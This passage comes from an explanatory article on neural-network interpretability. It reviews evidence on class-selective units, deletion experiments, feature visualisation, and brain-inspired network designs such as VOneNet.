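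A unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage deleting it would do. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to do less damage, though nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, selective units mattered no more than unselective ones. Morcos and Barrett (2018), writing for general readers in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, said that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones.

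The study also found that networks which generalise well depend less on any one unit. Deleting units did more damage when the researchers had shuffled some of the training labels, which forced the network to memorise them. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the five that generalised best withstood deletions better than the five that generalised worst. Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activity during training, made networks more robust to deletion and their units less selective.

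Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might be harmful, and that methods based on finding a unit's ideal input might be misleading. They cautioned that their results might not apply to feature detectors, because they had measured selectivity for classes rather than features.

An edge detector responds to edges on cats and lorries alike, so it has low class selectivity however sharply it is tuned to one orientation. The "unselective" units in these experiments could therefore include good feature detectors. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, describe a 2018 study by Ukita that is closer to the simple-cell analogy. It found that deleting units with high orientation selectivity impaired classification more than deleting units with low selectivity.

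### What the measurements can miss

Even for classes, the selectivity index can be a poor guide to how useful a unit is. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A unit that outputs 1 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle scores only 0.29, because it responds to five other classes as strongly as to its best one. But a unit that outputs 0.01 for cats and 0 for everything else scores the maximum of 1, although its output may be too weak to affect anything.

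Morcos and colleagues partly dealt with this by repeating their tests with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's output reveals about the class and so gives the animal unit a higher score. The results were similar. They also compared selectivity with the total size of a unit's weights, which earlier research had found to predict how much damage deleting the unit does. The two were unrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively related in the CIFAR-10 network. So a unit's importance can be predictable, but class selectivity is the wrong measure to use.

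Measuring a unit's importance by average accuracy across all classes can also hide large effects on a few. If deleting a unit lowers a network's accuracy on cats by 18 percentage points but raises it by 2 points on each of the other nine classes, overall accuracy doesn't change. In 2018 Bolei Zhou and colleagues measured the accuracy lost in each class separately and, according to *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), found that accuracy on particular classes depended mainly on a few units. Leavitt and Morcos note that gains in other classes often cancelled these losses, and that the class that suffered wasn't always the one the unit was selective for.

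Redundancy can also hide a unit's importance. If two units both detect cats and the next layer needs only one of them, deleting either has no effect, but deleting both stops the network from recognising cats. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues, who confirmed the 2018 result when they deleted units one at a time. When they deleted increasing numbers of units together, however, their results suggested that selectivity was beneficial.

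*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports the same problem in a language model. One readable unit distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words, but removing its contribution changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper's explanation is that training spread the distinction over many units, and it recommends deleting a whole direction in activation space instead. If deleting a single unit has almost no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the feature.

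Deletions that have an effect can also be hard to interpret, because the rest of the system reacts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region immediately disrupts a finch's song, but permanent damage to the region has only a temporary effect, apparently because sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits. In language models, later components can partly compensate for a deleted one, by an amount that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues conclude that showing that a component matters is separate from showing which operation it performs. Showing the operation requires a prediction about where, when and how the output should change.

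### Changing selectivity during training

Deletion also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place, since the rest of the network learned to work with the deleted unit present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity during training. They trained networks to minimise

ordinary classification error − α × average class selectivity

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. The average covers the convolutional layers but leaves out the output layer, whose units have to be selective for classes. The researchers trained 20 networks at each setting. The table shows what happened when they discouraged selectivity in ResNet18, a convolutional network, trained on Tiny ImageNet:

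| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | Statistically the same as with α = 0 |

A moderate penalty improved accuracy by two percentage points, and the network could lose about two-thirds of its class selectivity without losing accuracy. A second network, trained on CIFAR-10, lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2 points when it fell by a factor of 20. A third lost about 1 point when its selectivity fell by a factor of 10.

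Rewarding selectivity did much more harm. Even the smallest reward significantly reduced ResNet18's accuracy, and with α at 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. Most units were still active for at least 80% of images at a setting where accuracy had already dropped, which suggests that the drop did not happen because units had become "selective" by being inactive for almost every image.

A network could avoid the penalty by moving its class selectivity from single units to weighted combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the combinations with the highest class selectivity. The maximum they found also fell with a stronger penalty, so the networks hadn't simply moved their selectivity into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed roughly the same at every setting, so class-selective combinations remained available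 there even when single units were less selective.

Leavitt and Morcos concluded that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. Their evidence is strong, at least for convolutional image classifiers, the only networks they tested. But it isn't strong evidence against feature detectors in general. A network whose units detected fur, wheels and vertical edges would have fairly low class selectivity, because many classes share those features. Rewarding class selectivity might even do harm by discouraging such shared detectors. However, the researchers saw similar effects when they rewarded or penalized selectivity only in the last three layers, where shared detectors presumably matter less.

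### Interventions with specific effects

The best evidence that interpretable units do what their labels suggest comes from experiments that test for a specific change in the output. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), David Bau and colleagues applied their method of labelling units to networks that generate pictures. When they switched off units that matched trees, trees disappeared from the generated scenes while much of the rest stayed the same. When they switched on units that matched doors, doors appeared, but mostly in sensible places such as walls and not in the sky. Later layers evidently combined the door signal with information about the surroundings, so the units' effect depended on more than their own activity.

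Two years later, in *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*, Bau and colleagues studied a network that classifies scenes. They found the four units in one layer whose removal most impaired its recognition of ski resorts. These units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from about 81% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%.

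This is compatible with the 2018 deletion study. Bau and colleagues chose units because they mattered for one class, then found that the features those units detected made sense for that class, whereas Morcos and colleagues ranked units by class selectivity and measured the effect on all classes together. A snow detector might well respond to ski resorts, glaciers and igloos. It would then help recognise each of them without being very selective for any.

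Deleting groups of units has even clearer effects. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained a version of AlexNet to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph, without category labels. They then showed it images that brain researchers use to locate category-selective regions in people, and found units that responded more to faces, bodies, scenes or written words than to other things. They trained a simple classifier on the network's output and measured how deleting each group of units affected recognition of the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

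Deleting the face units lowered accuracy on the ten most affected categories by an average of 53 percentage points, where accuracy is how often the right answer was among the network's top five guesses. Deleting the scene units raised accuracy on the same categories by 2.4 points. The researchers used separate images to choose the ten categories and to measure the changes in accuracy, to avoid picking out chance results.

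They also found that the more a category activated a group of units, the more deleting that group impaired recognition of that category. The average correlation was −0.57, so activity explained about a third of the variation in damage. For random groups of the same size, the correlation was close to zero. What a group of similar units responds to is therefore some evidence of what the network uses it for.

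The names of the groups were much less informative. Deleting the face units most impaired recognition of several dog breeds and of objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Deleting the word units affected recognition of insects, padlocks and wallets. ImageNet has no categories for faces or words, so the experiment couldn't test recognition of those directly. Still, someone who knew only that a unit responded most strongly to faces would probably not have guessed that the network needed it to recognise dogs.

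*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes experiments that activated and suppressed face-selective units in Topo-Omni, a model that processes images and language. When the researchers pushed 15% of these units towards their response to faces, the model reported a face in nearly every image. They also suppressed the most selective 10% of these units in the part of the model that processes images, and concluded that the model needs them to recognise faces. This is good evidence that later layers use the activity of these units as a sign of a face, but, as with the deletion of face units in AlexNet, the evidence concerns a group and not any single unit.

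### Different patterns under one name

Two units can both count as "face-selective" even if one responds only to faces and the other responds to almost everything, but slightly more to faces. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) examined how much this difference matters by comparing 35 trained networks with brain scans from eight people.

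All the trained networks had units selective for faces, bodies and scenes, while none of the 20 untrained ones met the same standard for all three. The researchers then averaged the responses of each selective group to each of 515 photographs. Responses in the brain's main face area were almost identical from one person to the next, with a median correlation of 0.98 after correcting for noise. The face units of the best-matching network fell short of this human benchmark by 0.32. The gap was 0.25 for bodies and 0.31 for scenes.

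The networks' face units distinguished human from animal faces more sharply than the brain's face area did. The brain's scene area responded much less to scenes with people in them, and this effect was weaker in the networks' scene units. When researchers used a different standard set of test images, they also identified very different units in the networks. So whether a network unit counts as a "face unit" depends partly on which faces and other objects the researcher shows the network.

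Dipani and Ratan Murty also did a deletion experiment. They used all the units in a layer to predict activity in the brain's face, body and scene areas, then removed the category-selective units. This hardly worsened the predictions, but using only the selective units made them much worse. Hu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that selectivity poorly predicts a unit's importance for a task. However, the experiment tested how well a network predicts brain scans, not how well it recognises images, so the results don't conflict with the recognition deficits that Prince and colleagues found.

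The two groups differ over how brain-like the selective units are. Prince and colleagues predicted responses in a face area from their network's face units with a correlation of 0.58, and considered this a success because simpler models did much worse. Dipani and Ratan Murty compared networks with other people's brains, which is a much harder standard. Their brain scans also averaged over many cells, so the study doesn't show whether any single unit resembles a single cell.

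### How well do favourite images describe a unit?

People name most units by looking at the images that activate them most, so it matters how well people can predict a unit's behaviour from those images. In a 2021 study of InceptionV1, Judy Borowski and colleagues showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People who saw synthetic images, made by a program to activate the unit as strongly as possible, were right 82% of the time, while those who saw real photographs found by searching a collection were right 92% of the time.

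*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the test to nine networks. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and were trained on anywhere from about a million to 400 million images.

None of the networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old, and the newest designs were slightly worse. Interpretability scores with real photographs were all around 80%, while accuracy on ImageNet varied from about 60% to 85%. There were good reasons to expect larger networks and those trained on more images to be easier to interpret. A network with more units has less need for superposition, so each unit could have a clearer meaning. Networks trained on more images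 also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people use too.

Real photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network where the researchers tested both. Synthetic images gave much better results with a ResNet50 trained to resist tiny input changes that would otherwise fool it than with the ordinary ResNet50, but real photographs were still far more helpful.

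The 80% score comes from tests that used the photographs in the dataset that activated each unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme photographs, people did much worse. The images that activate a unit most describe the top of its range reasonably well, but most images a network processes activate the unit less strongly.

Researchers have begun to use AI models to make this kind of judgement. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a model that processes both images and text classifies a unit as responding to one feature or several, based on the 20 images, out of 50,000, that activate the unit most. The researchers varied the number of images and checked the method with a separate prediction task. But 20 images are only 0.04% of the set, and they can all look alike even if the unit also responds to something else, as with the dog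 direction in the previous section.

### Pictures that don't reflect the network

A more serious problem with synthetic images is that a network may process them differently from photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed how to build a network whose units behave normally on photographs but yield arbitrary pictures when a program searches for the input that activates them most.

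For example, let *N* be a unit's normal response and *P* its response to a picture that the builder has chosen, both between 0 and 100. Let *s* be 1 if the input looks like a photograph and 0 if it doesn't. The builder replaces the unit with

ReLU(*N* − 100(1 − *s*)) + ReLU(*P* − 100*s*)

For a photograph, the second term is zero, so the output is *N*, as before. For any other input, the first term is zero, so the output is *P*. If a program starts from random noise and gradually changes it to increase the output, the noise will therefore come to resemble the builder's picture, which may be unrelated to the photographs that activate the unit.

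Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks, which don't contain deliberate traps like this, also process synthetic images very differently from natural ones. They also proved that synthetic images can be a reliable guide only for a very limited class of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general. A synthetic image can still be accurate, but a researcher needs other evidence that it reflects how the unit treats normal input, such as tests with drawn curves and rotated photographs, which the OpenAI group used on its curve detectors.

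Researchers can test a visualization of a network by changing the network and seeing whether the visualization changes too. In their position paper on falsifiable research, Leavitt and Morcos describe how Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's decision. Many of the methods produced nearly the same maps after the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, and some of the maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. The maps had looked convincing because people find edges meaningful, but they revealed little about what the network had learned.

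## Is the brain's design a reason to build networks the same way?

The case for building networks with brain-like units starts from the brain's success. Animals have needed to see for hundreds of millions of years, and those that saw badly left fewer offspring, so the visual cortex is probably a good solution. It also uses little energy. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* reports that producing impulses takes more than half of the brain's energy, and that cortical cells fire only about once a second on average. At least part of the design is also easy to understand, since Hubel and Wiesel could describe what made a simple cell fire in a few words. These advantages suggest that engineers need a reason not to copy it.

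Whittington and Dorrell make the most careful version of this argument, because they explain why readability would come with the rest. They distinguish biological details that serve the brain's computation from details that constrain it. Similarly, the way a manufacturer treats silicon is vital to a computer but doesn't limit which programs it can run, whereas a finite memory does. They think that surprisingly few biological details constrain the brain, and that those few rule out changes that would otherwise make no difference to what a network computes:

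- Scale: a cell could fire three times as much through connections a third as strong, with the same effect on the next cell. But firing and strong connections both cost energy. If the cost is the sum of their squares, an activity of 2 and a weight of 3 cost 13, while an activity of 6 and a weight of 1 cost 37.
- Rotation: cells could carry mixtures of features instead of one each, but firing rates can't be negative, which often makes mixtures more expensive.
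- Permutation: two cells could swap places and keep their connections, but long connections take up space and energy, so it pays to put similar cells close together.

Without these freedoms, a cell's tuning can reveal which algorithm the brain is using. Whittington and Dorrell conclude that the brain is easier to interpret than people often think, though they call their thesis "a long way from substantiated".

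### Do better networks become more like brains?

If the brain's way of recognising objects were the best one, networks should come to resemble the brain as they improve. They did for several years, but the trend then reversed, according to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025). To measure the resemblance, researchers fit a network's units to recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, then use the fit to predict the cells' responses to new images. The predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when the best ones explained roughly half of the variance in the cells' responses. Among more accurate networks, the predictions got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classifies ImageNet photographs better than people do, matched the cells about as well as a network from 2019.

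Linsley and colleagues think the newer networks rely on different features. They asked people to mark the parts of photographs that matter for recognising the object, and compared these with the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. The most accurate networks matched people's markings less closely, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks. But when the team trained networks to use the parts people had marked, the networks also became better at predicting the monkey cells. Engineers can therefore make networks more brain-like, but they have to train them specifically for this.

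This is good evidence that the brain's solution isn't the only good one. It doesn't show that brain-like networks are worse, because brains didn't evolve to classify ImageNet images, and a network that relies on watermarks may fail on images without them. As with other Brain-Score results, the predictions also don't show whether any single unit resembles a cell.

### Limits that computers may not share

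A solution that works very well for a brain can be pointless for a computer. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* describes how the energy needed for firing changes the best code for a single cell. The cell should use all its response levels equally often if firing takes no energy, but favour low rates if firing takes a lot.

Suppose a cell can send 0, 1, 2 or 3 impulses in a short period, without noise:

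| Share of periods with 0, 1, 2 and 3 impulses | Average impulses | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.5 | 2 bits |
| 53%, 27%, 13%, 7% | 0.73 | 1.64 bits |

The second code halves the firing and loses only 18% of the information, which is an excellent bargain for a brain. A computer that spends the same energy on storing a 0 as on storing a 3 would lose the information and save nothing. (Hardware that skips zeros would get some of the saving back.)

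The brain's own limit on activity is uncertain. Peter Lennie estimated that less than 1% of the human brain can be substantially active at once. According to *Synaptic E-I Balance Underlies Efficient Neural Coding*, this figure is wrong because Lennie based it on the energy impulses use in cold-blooded animals, and warm-blooded animals produce them much more efficiently. Even so, impulses use enough energy to favour codes with few active cells.

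Engineers can still choose to adopt the brain's limits. They can forbid negative activity and penalise large activities and weights, as Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues did in the small networks that developed separate units for separate factors. But the reason for these constraints is then that they make units readable, rather than that brains are short of energy, and engineers have to weigh that benefit against any loss of accuracy.

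### Readability as a by-product

Natural selection favored traits that helped animals survive, whether or not a physiologist could label the cells involved. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, describing both biological and artificial neural networks as complex systems "designed for performance rather than transparency". If nothing selected for readability, the brain would be readable only by coincidence.

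But selection for one trait often produces another. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) simulated the evolution of networks. In some runs they selected only for performance, and in others they also penalized connections. The networks that evolved under the penalty were significantly more modular, meaning that they consisted of subunits with few connections between them. They also adapted faster to new conditions, although Clune and colleagues had not selected for either trait.

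The simulations show that connection costs can produce modules, but not that they did so in real brains. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* lists several rival explanations, including gene duplication and environments in which the same subproblems keep recurring in new combinations. If changing environments produced the brain's modules, an engineer who penalized connections to imitate the brain would be copying the wrong cause.

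Modules also don't guarantee cells that are easy to interpret, since a module that deals only with faces could consist entirely of cells that mix several facial features. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, says that biological neurons typically encode several human-understandable concepts at once. For example, dopamine cells signal both how valuable a stimulus is and how much it stands out. Whittington and Dorrell use dopamine cells to support the opposing view, because their firing helped researchers realise that the brain learns from errors in its predictions of reward. They can both be right, because researchers can still learn about the algorithm from a cell that carries two signals, as long as they can separate the signals.

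Brains may still be easier to interpret than artificial networks. Mineault and colleagues say that work on superposition and sparse coding suggests artificial networks have denser and more tangled representations. They add that the brain's grouping of similarly tuned cells may also help. If so, the brain's design makes it partly interpretable as a by-product.

### What would replace edges in language?

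An edge is easy to define without looking at a brain, as a place where brightness changes sharply, and sparse coding finds edges in photographs without information about cells. Language and planning have no agreed counterpart to edges. The basic elements of a sentence could be letters, words, grammatical roles or ideas, and researchers have no statistical method that identifies the right one the way sparse coding identifies edges. So even if simple cells were the ideal first stage for vision, an engineer building a language model wouldn't know what its "simple cells" should detect.

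The best reply is evidence from the prefrontal cortex, far from the eyes. Whittington and Dorrell cite studies in which single frontal cells responded to surprisingly abstract things, such as the general structure of a sequence of actions, reversing a sequence, or progress towards a goal. Cells can evidently have describable meanings even when the input contains nothing like an edge.

These examples are encouraging, but the experimenters had designed the tasks, so they had a short list of variables to look for. Nobody has such a list for ordinary conversation. Whittington and Dorrell name language and vision as domains that lack a precise description of what the system has to compute. Engineers can therefore copy the general constraints and see what features emerge, but they can't specify the features in advance.

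### Copying only the describable cells

For decades, physiologists tended to record the cells that responded well to their stimuli, so the textbook picture may describe the part of the cortex that is easiest to describe. An engineer who copies the textbook could leave out something essential. A tidy network with only the two single-meaning cells wouldn't work in the earlier example of an animal combining a cue with a task.

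Newer methods partly address this worry. Lad and colleagues produced useful descriptions for most of the monkey cells they could model, including many that don't fit the simple-cell picture. But their method found what excites a cell most, and a design also needs to reproduce the rest of the cell's behaviour.

Mineault and colleagues recommend copying specific beneficial properties of the brain rather than the whole brain. This is sensible when engineers can test the property by itself, as they can with resistance to misleading images. Copying single-meaning cells is harder to justify, because nobody knows how much of the brain's performance depends on cells without a single meaning. The brain's design is therefore a good reason to try certain constraints, but not much reason to expect the resulting networks to perform better.

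### A method borrowed from physiology

Researchers borrowed from neuroscience to explain networks as well as to design them. In their paper on falsifiable research, Leavitt and Morcos trace the practice of measuring single units' selectivity to a tradition running from Charles Sherrington in 1906 through Hubel and Wiesel to Barlow. They think this approach encourages researchers to trust their intuitions about small systems when studying very large ones.

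Intuitions from low dimensions can fail badly in high dimensions. A bell curve in one dimension has most of its values near the centre. But when points in 100 dimensions follow a bell curve along every axis, nearly all of them lie between 8 and 12 standard deviations from the centre, which leaves the middle almost empty. Leavitt and Morcos compare the shape to a soap bubble.

They also warn that researchers can see what they already believe in a striking picture, as in a Rorschach test, and that people may pick the units that look best. In a network trained only to predict text, one well-known unit, the "sentiment neuron", tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers deleted it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

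Leavitt and Morcos ask for claims that an experiment could refute, and show how to improve a bad one:

1. "Feature-selective units are the foundation of the network's function." No result could refute this, because "foundation" is too vague.
2. "If selectivity is important, we should find selective units." This is testable, but some selective units might exist by chance or do nothing.
3. "If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, deleting selective units should lower accuracy." This is about cause and effect.
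4. "Deleting curve-selective units should lower accuracy on images with curves, in proportion to each unit's selectivity." A rival claim is that the network relies more on curve directions spread over many units, in which case silencing such a direction should do more damage than deleting single units.

The fourth version is much better because either result would be informative, but it still needs a control. A direction that spans many units may carry more activity than a single unit, so silencing it could do more damage regardless of what it represents. Researchers would therefore also have to silence random directions that carry the same amount of activity.

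The field has only partly followed this advice. In April 2026, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* called mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science", which still depends heavily on human judgement and has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

### Six questions about an edge detector

Hu and colleagues read the history of neuroscience as a warning. Physiologists first proposed that selective cells, such as face cells, explain how the brain recognises objects. Over several decades, neuroscientists split that question into smaller ones about what cells represent, how populations organise the information and how later stages read it out. Each of these needed its own evidence. Hu and colleagues think that interpretability researchers have been repeating this history with image networks, and propose principles to make the process shorter.

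Suppose a researcher finds a unit in an image classifier that responds strongly to vertical edges. The principles turn into six questions:

| Question | Test for the edge unit |
|---|---|
| Does the finding depend on the measurement? | Use photographs and drawn lines as well as gratings |
| Is a single unit the right thing to study? | Leave the unit out and see whether the others still carry the edge's angle |
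| Does the network use the information? | Change the signal for the angle and see whether later layers change |
| What operation does the unit perform? | Work out which later units should change if it marks outlines, and which if it measures shading |
| How do the parts depend on one another? | Silence the unit alone, then together with similar units, and watch the curve units they feed |
| What stays the same in other networks? | Retrain from new starting weights and see whether edges still combine into curves |

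Hu and colleagues call the choice of what to study a hypothesis. A researcher with a tool for inspecting units will find units, and may then assume that the network's computation is organised in units. The same applies to tools for finding directions or circuits. Testing the levels above and below can expose the mistake.

Information present in a system is also easily mistaken for information the system uses. Researchers can work out an object's category from activity in much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Similarly, a program might read an edge's angle from one layer of a network even if later units don't use it.

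A mouse experiment shows why silencing one part may not be enough. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a motor area in each half of its brain holds activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. Each side can apparently keep the plan and restore it to the other, which neither experiment would have shown alone. Two similar edge units could back each other up in the same way.

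Retraining a network can show that individual units were the wrong thing to study. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that language models use fairly similar algorithms throughout training and across model sizes, even when different components carry them out. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same activity can also find different features that span the same subspace. If networks always combine edges into curves but the units that detect the edges change, a stable explanation would describe how the edges are combined.

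Few findings would pass all six tests. The OpenAI group's work on curve detectors does well on measurement, because the group used several kinds of stimulus. It also does well on the unit's operation, which the group reproduced with handwritten weights. It provides much less evidence of how much the classifier relies on those units. The principles therefore help identify what evidence is missing, although Hu and colleagues don't say how much is enough to answer each question.

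The principles also clarify the aim of designers of single-meaning units, who want to build networks in which the single unit is the right thing to study. If they succeed, they will have answered only one of the six questions.

### Networks are easier to study than brains

Physiologists studied single cells partly because an electrode could record only one or a few at a time. Researchers studying artificial networks don't have that limit. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah points out that they can record every unit's response to millions of images without noise, read every weight, and delete or rewrite any part. They can also all study exactly the same network. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting cell soon loses access to it, but anyone can examine the car detector that Olah's group found in InceptionV1.

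Shared weights also help by reducing the number of distinct units to study. Human V1 has about 150 million cells, while the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct units. One person working full-time could study all of those units in six months at an hour each, while studying V1 at an hour per cell would take about 75,000 years. Convolutional networks are the most common example of weight sharing.

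Olah also sees synthetic images as an advantage, since anything in them is there because it made the unit respond more. Later work by Geirhos and colleagues weakens this argument, because a network may process such images quite differently from photographs.

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, which weakens one argument for brain-like units. Cells that each mean something by themselves are especially useful when researchers can record only a few of them. With full access, researchers can calculate any weighted combination of units exactly, so a feature spread over 100 units is no harder to measure than a feature in one. They still have to work out which combinations to look at, and single-meaning units would help by giving them a short list of candidates to try.

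### Cells or populations?

In 2021 David Barack and John Krakauer contrasted two ways of explaining how brains think. They named one after Sherrington, who studied reflexes, and the other after John Hopfield, who showed how a network can compute through the joint activity of many cells. A Sherringtonian explanation identifies particular cells and the connections between them. A Hopfieldian explanation describes a space of possible activity patterns and how a population of cells moves through it. Individual cells matter only for what they contribute to that movement.

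The Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian accounts differ in how they explain experiments in which monkeys judge the direction of moving dots. In the Sherringtonian account, cells in one area signal motion, and cells in another add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. But many cells in the second area don't show this steady build-up individually, although it appears when researchers combine their activity. In the Hopfieldian account, the decision is the path that the whole population's activity takes. Both sides accept that populations carry information, but they disagree about whether the cells explain the population's behaviour or the other way round.

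A workshop at CCN (2023), a computational neuroscience conference, brought Barack, Krakauer and Whittington together to try to reconcile the two views. Its organisers said the population view had become more popular because recording equipment had improved and single-cell activity had not explained much of cognition.

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues applied the contrast to AI. They classed mechanistic interpretability as Sherringtonian, because it explains networks by units and circuits, and proposed a Hopfieldian alternative for language models. To study honesty, for example, they give a model pairs of prompts that call for honest and dishonest answers, record its activity, and fit a linear model to find a direction that separates the two. They can then monitor or change the model's activity along that direction. Their methods raised accuracy on TruthfulQA,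 a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 18.1 percentage points over the model's ordinary score. *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (2024) applies the same idea to the intermediate steps that language models write before answering.

Zou and colleagues also argue that circuits can't fully explain networks even in principle, partly because some networks keep working when researchers remove whole layers. This seems too strong, as a network with several redundant circuits could also keep working without those layers. Their results show that researchers can use a direction to change what a model does, but they don't show how the model produces its output. An "honesty direction" raises the same questions as an edge detector, including whether the model uses it and what operation it performs.

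If the Hopfieldian view is right, requiring every unit to have one meaning targets the wrong level, since a population can be well organised even if its individual cells seem disordered. Whittington and Dorrell reply that looking only at populations can hide important differences. Place cells typically fire when an animal is in one particular place, while grid cells fire at many regularly spaced places. The two populations look very similar when summarised with PCA, but the individual cells are obviously different and seem to serve different purposes. Whittington and Dorrell admit that other population methods would distinguish the two populations, and they don't claim that single cells are the only way to find an algorithm, only that they offer extra clues. An engineer who aligns features with units would keep those clues and could still study the population, so the remaining question is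 how much the constraint reduces performance.

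## What happens when networks are built with brain-like or single-meaning units?

Engineers who build networks that copy V1 mostly want them to still recognise objects in noisy or blurred pictures, while those who try to give each unit one meaning want networks that people can understand. Success at one aim isn't evidence of success at the other, so it matters what the builders of each design measured.

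### Fixing the first layer

The simplest way to copy V1 is to replace a convolutional network's first-layer filters with Gabor functions and leave them untrained. *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) did this to save energy and shorten training. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* instead trains the parameters of the Gabor functions rather than each filter weight. It cites Hubel and Wiesel, and tests whether the robustness of animal vision carries over to networks with similar filters. In 2022 Benjamin Evans and colleagues reported that networks with fixed Gabor filters handled noise better than ordinary networks did, as well as unfamiliar kinds of image such as line drawings and silhouettes.

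The best-known design of this kind is VOneNet, which Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues introduced in 2020. They had noticed that some networks were better than others at resisting adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to fool a network. The early layers of the resistant networks also predicted the responses of macaque V1 cells better. So they put a model of V1 at the front of a standard network:

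1. A bank of fixed Gabor filters processes the image. The program draws each filter's orientation, spatial frequency and size at random from distributions that physiologists measured in monkeys.
2. Of the 512 filter units, half behave like simple cells and half like complex cells.
3. The program adds random noise to each output, since real cells don't respond identically each time.
4. An ordinary network, trained in the usual way, takes over from there.

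A simple-cell unit applies a ReLU to its filter's output. A complex-cell unit uses two filters a quarter of a cycle apart and computes √(*a*² + *b*²) from their outputs, *a* and *b*. With the two seven-pixel filters from the section on natural scenes, a bright line gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the complex unit outputs 1. A dark line gives *a* = −1 and *b* = 0, so the simple unit outputs 0 but the complex unit still outputs 1. An edge gives *a* = −0.11 and *b* = 0.56, and the complex unit outputs 0.57. The complex unit therefore responds to lines and edges of either polarity, as many complex cells do.

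Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021) report in *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions* that VOneNets resisted adversarial attacks much better than the networks they were based on. VOneNets also rivalled networks that had been trained on such attacks, a kind of training that takes more computation. The gains against ordinary problems such as blur and fog were small.

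Later work added the stages before V1. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, built a front end that imitates the retina and LGN, with centre-surround filters and adjustments for local brightness and contrast. They trained each network on 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, then tested it on clean photographs and on 15 kinds of corruption, leaving out VOneNet's random noise. Averaging over the 15 kinds gives these accuracies for networks based on ResNet18:

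| Front end | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 22.0% |
| V1 | 57.4% | 24.3% |
| Retina and LGN | 57.6% | 24.7% |
| Both | 55.7% | 26.0% |

The benefits are cumulative, though accuracy on clean images falls by about two percentage points. But even the best network loses more than half its accuracy when the images are corrupted, so the biological front end fixes only a small part of the problem. The gain also depends on the network that follows the front end. The V1 stage alone improved accuracy on corrupted images by a relative 10.3% with ResNet18, but only 2.8% with VGG16, another standard network.

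Researchers are still developing these designs. *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* describes a pre-cortical stage tuned to match the responses of real cells more closely. Marques told the Champalimaud Foundation (2025) that his team had chosen to draw on biology rather than build ever larger models, which need massive datasets and a lot of computing power.

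### Which parts of V1 help?

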